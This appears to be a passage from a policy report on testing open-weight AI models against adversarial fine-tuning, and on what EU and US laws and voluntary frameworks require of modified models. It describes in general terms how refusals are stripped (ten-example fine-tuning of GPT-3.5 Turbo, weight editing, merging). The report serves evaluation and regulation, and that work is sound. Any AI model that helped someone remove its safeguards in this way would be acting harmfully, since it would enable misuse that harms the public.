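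The estimated effect of releasing an open model also depends on which alternative the evaluator compares it with. A closed model may be more capable, but an attacker will find it a poor substitute if its filters block the request and its owner can close the account. An evaluator who compares the open model with a helpful-only version of the closed model assumes that attackers can get past those filters, and so could underestimate the effect of the release.

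A series of releases can also raise the total risk substantially even if each one adds little. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test, experts consider 70 dangerous, and developers treat a rise of three points as immaterial. If each new release scores three points more than the last, the seventh will score 71, even though every developer truthfully reported a small marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

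Supporters of marginal risk could reply that a developer is responsible only for the risk its own release adds, and that withholding a new model would not remove those already available. This reply is good if the new release adds no risk, but weaker if it adds even a little. Developers may also cite one another's releases as the baseline. If one company releases a model after inadequate tests, the next can cite that model as proof that the capability is already available.

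A rising score also doesn't always mean that the danger is rising. Tse and colleagues include society's ability to withstand harm in their assessment, and open models can help defenders find and repair software flaws. The same score might indicate less danger a year later if defences have improved. But evaluators would need evidence of the improvement, and progress in computer security wouldn't make people safer from a biological weapon.

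Marginal risk helps a developer estimate what one release would change, while absolute risk shows whether the total risk has become unacceptable. A developer can report both by comparing its model with current alternatives and with a danger threshold. The threshold should change only for a stated reason, such as a measured improvement in defences, and not whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

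### What an evaluation report should state

When Meta released Llama 3.1, it publicly described its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single sentence, which said it had found no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. Bowen and colleagues could not tell from this whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards. A useful report would identify the exact weights file, ideally with a checksum (a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered). It would also describe any filters, system prompt and tools. If evaluators used a helpful-only version, the report should give its refusal rate, because companies have used terms such as "low-refusal" without defining them.

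The report should also show how hard the evaluators tried by giving the number of attempts, the training methods and settings tested, the amount of data and computing power used, and both the best and average results. The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion, because a small chance of success on each attempt can become a large chance over many attempts.

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes:

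- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the subject
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time

Evaluators would choose the level of each before the tests, as medical researchers specify their analysis before a trial. This would make it harder to decide afterwards that a successful attack was unrealistic. Zhang found only a few detailed descriptions of attackers in the published safety policies of 12 developers. The company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies used terms such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and four did not describe an attacker for weapons or cyberattacks.

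Attacks in different studies can't be compared by their dollar budgets alone. Casper and colleagues note that different researchers measure attacks in tokens, training steps, computing power or effort. Reporting all of these would help readers see whether a model resisted a serious attack or only a long one with poor data.

The report should then list the kinds of change it covers. Besides using LoRA and full fine-tuning, people can delete weights, edit them directly, merge models, compress a model or train another model on its answers. If the evaluators did not test the model with a search engine or after merging, the report should say so. It should also say that companies need to repeat the safeguard tests after their own harmless fine-tuning.

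An evaluation also needs an expiry date, because attack methods improve and computing power gets cheaper while the released file stays the same. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model well above its advertised capability. While building a model, developers already allow for change between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set a safety buffer, measured in computing power or months, and test whether the model is still at least that far from a dangerous threshold.

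A similar buffer could help set the expiry date for a released model. Suppose evaluators test attacks costing up to $4 million, although they expect attackers to have only $1 million. If the cost of the same attack halves every year, it will fall to $1 million after two years. In general,

time to expiry = halving time × log₂(tested budget / attacker's budget)

Evaluators would have to estimate the halving time, and a sudden discovery could make the result obsolete much sooner. The report should therefore also name events that would require a new test. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. For weights that are already public, a cheaper attack or a newly published dataset should also prompt a retest.

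People can keep using an open-weight model after its evaluation expires, so the developer should choose a buffer large enough to cover the years they are likely to use it. After the expiry date, other developers should stop using the old result as a baseline for their own releases until someone has retested the model with current methods.

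## What laws and risk frameworks ask about modified models

Laws on advanced AI models mostly apply to the companies that develop them. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model may have few duties under these laws, even if the change removes the model's refusals. Under European Union guidance, whether responsibility passes to the person who made the change depends mainly on how much computing power the change took.

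### Becoming the provider of a modified model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The company that places such a model on the EU market under its own name is its "provider". The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

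Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models (including through adversarial testing), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these extra duties.

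The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the Commission addressed this in guidelines. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses this as an indication:

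compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original training

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the change and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the further duties for such models, including evaluation.

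Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

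### The compute test for a LoRA run

For an ordinary transformer, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the original training took roughly 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the model with LoRA on 5 million tokens, enough for thousands of short examples. The formula gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is an upper estimate, because LoRA skips about a third of the computation in full fine-tuning.

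| Training of Llama 3 8B | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times |
| LoRA run | 5 million | at most 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | one millionth |
| Longer full fine-tuning run | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 1/17,000 |

The longer run uses about as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore filtered biology knowledge to a slightly smaller model. Even that much training would be far too little to make someone a provider.

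The number of parameters is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out of the comparison. Someone who trains all the weights passes the threshold only if they use more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3 8B, that means more than 5 trillion tokens. With LoRA, it would take about 7.5 trillion.

The fallback figures can be stricter than the ordinary test. If a systemic-risk model took 10²⁶ operations to train, the ordinary threshold is a third of that, or 3.3 × 10²⁵, but a modifier who could not estimate the original figure would have to use 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that keeps its training compute secret could lower the threshold for its customers by a factor of ten, although an ordinary LoRA run would still fall below it.

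The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects modifications that meet the threshold to change the model significantly, and acknowledges that few current ones may qualify. The test is easy to apply. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise its records can tell that it isn't a provider without asking a lawyer whether the model's "generality" has changed.

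But compute measures the amount of training, not its effect. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A similar change to an open-weight model with systemic risk could use a negligible share of the original compute and still greatly increase what a malicious user could do with the model.

The guidelines could still cover such a case, since the one-third test is only indicative and the Commission promises to consider each case individually. The Commission could argue that removing refusals significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Still,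 the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a modifier far below the threshold has little reason to expect a fine under these rules.

### Responsibility below the threshold

The original developer remains the provider of the model it released. The Commission shifts responsibility after a very large modification partly because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how the systemic risk would change. That reasoning suggests that the original provider should consider changes it can foresee. Thousands of refusal-free models are already on Hugging Face, so the developer of a new open-weight model should expect that someone may remove its refusals. This is an inference from the Commission's reasoning, but it is a good argument for including altered versions in the original risk assessment.

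Developers can't use the one-third test to avoid duties for their own later versions. BioDiritto explains that when the same provider fine-tunes, compresses or merges its model, the guidelines generally treat the result as part of the original model's lifecycle. It is less clear who made the modification when a customer uses a company's fine-tuning service, because the customer chooses the data but the company runs the training and holds the weights. The European Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

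The model rules may not require anyone to test a smaller open-weight model for dangerous capabilities. Llama 3 8B took far less than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the Act does not presume systemic risk, and a person who fine-tunes it with LoRA does not become a provider. Some open models are also exempt from the ordinary documentation duties, including the duty to record test results. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone modify it and pass on the modified version, although the licence may include proportionate safety restrictions on use. Limits based on the number of users disqualify a licence, and Llama 3's licence has such a limit, so the exemption does not seem to cover it.

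People who fine-tune models may still have duties under other parts of the Act, depending on what they do with the result. For example, since 2 August 2026, companies that offer a new chatbot have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A company that makes a system for screening job applicants will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. In 2026, the EU postponed the deadline to this date, as Mayer Brown explains.

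The same amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output. It has no compute threshold, so someone who sells a system based on an image model altered with little compute can break the law even if they are not the model's provider.

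Laws outside the AI Act still apply. The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability, so falling below the one-third threshold does not protect a modifier from a claim for damages.

### Elicitation in the EU Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but leaves much of the method open. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply, and companies choose whether to sign the Code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that signatories who follow the Code comply with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. The Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so contrary evidence could probably overturn the presumption.

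Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They identify and analyse the systemic risks, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. They also run simpler evaluations at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people get access.

The most relevant provision for fine-tuning is in an appendix on elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of missing a capability or being deceived by the model, and their elicitation must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse it. Examples of suitable methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing time and tools.

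The Code mentions fine-tuning only as an example, so it does not expressly require fine-tuning in every evaluation. But for an open-weight model, the duty to match likely misusers seems to require it anyway, because an evaluator who only wrote prompts could do less with the model than many of them. This argument is weaker for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune.

Under the Code, signatories also review their safety framework at least every 12 months while the model is on the market, and sooner if they have good reason to think it is no longer adequate. One such reason is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A cheap new method for removing refusals would fit this description. Signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers, for example through agreements to share information about risks. A developer can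 realistically make such agreements with a few business customers, but not with everyone who downloads its weights.

When assessing a new version, a signatory can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate" to the model's risks. After harmless fine-tuning, earlier biology results may meet this condition, but earlier refusal results probably don't.

### State laws and federal guidance in the United States

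California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

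Fine-tuning compute therefore helps determine whether a developer's model is large enough to regulate under SB 53, while under the EU's one-third test it determines whether someone other than the original developer becomes responsible. A person who adds a small LoRA adapter to a very large model does not become a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on the compute that the developer itself used or plans to use.

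Developers covered by SB 53 must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer and does not expressly require worst-case fine-tuning, so a company could follow its framework in full without testing what others could do with the weights.

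New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required large developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This requirement was closer to a rule on modified models than anything in California's SB 53. Later amendments made the act much more like SB 53, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what developers must do once the act takes effect.

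The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary draft guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advises developers to consider how malicious actors could get around safeguards, and to judge a model's risk against what people can already do with other tools.

### A framework for open-weight models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse and colleagues, November 2026) recommends treating capability evaluations under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". It also recommends that evaluators have full access to the weights and test other changes, such as pruning, merging, compression and direct editing.

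The authors come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. The framework has no legal force, and no regulator checks whether companies follow it. Z.ai's role in writing the recommendation is still notable, because Z.ai is a major developer of open-weight models and the recommendation would make its own releases slower and more expensive.

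The framework sorts models into three zones. The green zone allows a full open-weight release, but only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and possible altered versions, including versions that don't refuse requests. The yellow zone calls for restricted or gradual release, such as access for approved researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If evaluators move a model into the red zone after its weights are public, hosting platforms and others have to limit the damage.

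Tse and colleagues also recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A score that is acceptable behind a company's filters may be too high once anyone can fine-tune the model. This recommendation follows from the evidence on fine-tuning. However, their recommendation for worst-case testing does not specify an attacker's budget, an amount of training or a passing score, so two developers could run very different tests and both claim to have followed it.

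Another weakness is that the amount of testing depends partly on how a model compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and simpler evaluation for those well below them. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model could qualify for the simpler evaluation and still be able to help with a biological weapon.

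China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has put more emphasis on disclosure. Tse and colleagues write that, under its framework, model providers and open-source communities should develop shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. Such rules may help a careful company but are unlikely to stop someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals.

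Some companies worry that concern about altered models will lead to a ban, and an industry letter in July 2026 opposed prohibiting open weights. The case against a general ban is strong, because it would also end the benefits of open weights for research, privacy and defence. Requiring developers to guarantee the safety of every altered version could have the same effect, since no developer could do it. Requiring them to run worst-case fine-tuning at a stated budget and publish the results is much less restrictive, and companies can consistently support that while opposing a ban.

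### What each text requires

None of these texts expressly requires every developer of an open-weight model to test altered versions before release. The EU Code comes closest, but only for companies that sign it and have a model with systemic risk.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Tests of altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Requires adversarial testing of systemic-risk models, without specifying fine-tuning |
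| European Commission's guidelines | Not binding, but guide enforcement | Give modifiers a duty to evaluate only if they become providers of a systemic-risk model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Requires signatories to match likely misusers, with fine-tuning as an example |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No express requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Passed in 2025 with a provision on modification, then amended to follow SB 53 more closely |
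| NIST's draft guidance | Voluntary | Recommends considering how attackers could defeat safeguards |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Voluntary | Recommends worst-case fine-tuning before every frontier open-weight release |

The voluntary texts could still affect what the law requires in practice. Signatories to the EU Code commit to state-of-the-art evaluation, and the state of the art changes with what leading developers do. If more of these developers fine-tune their open-weight models as an attacker would and publish the results, signatories will find it harder to justify omitting such tests.
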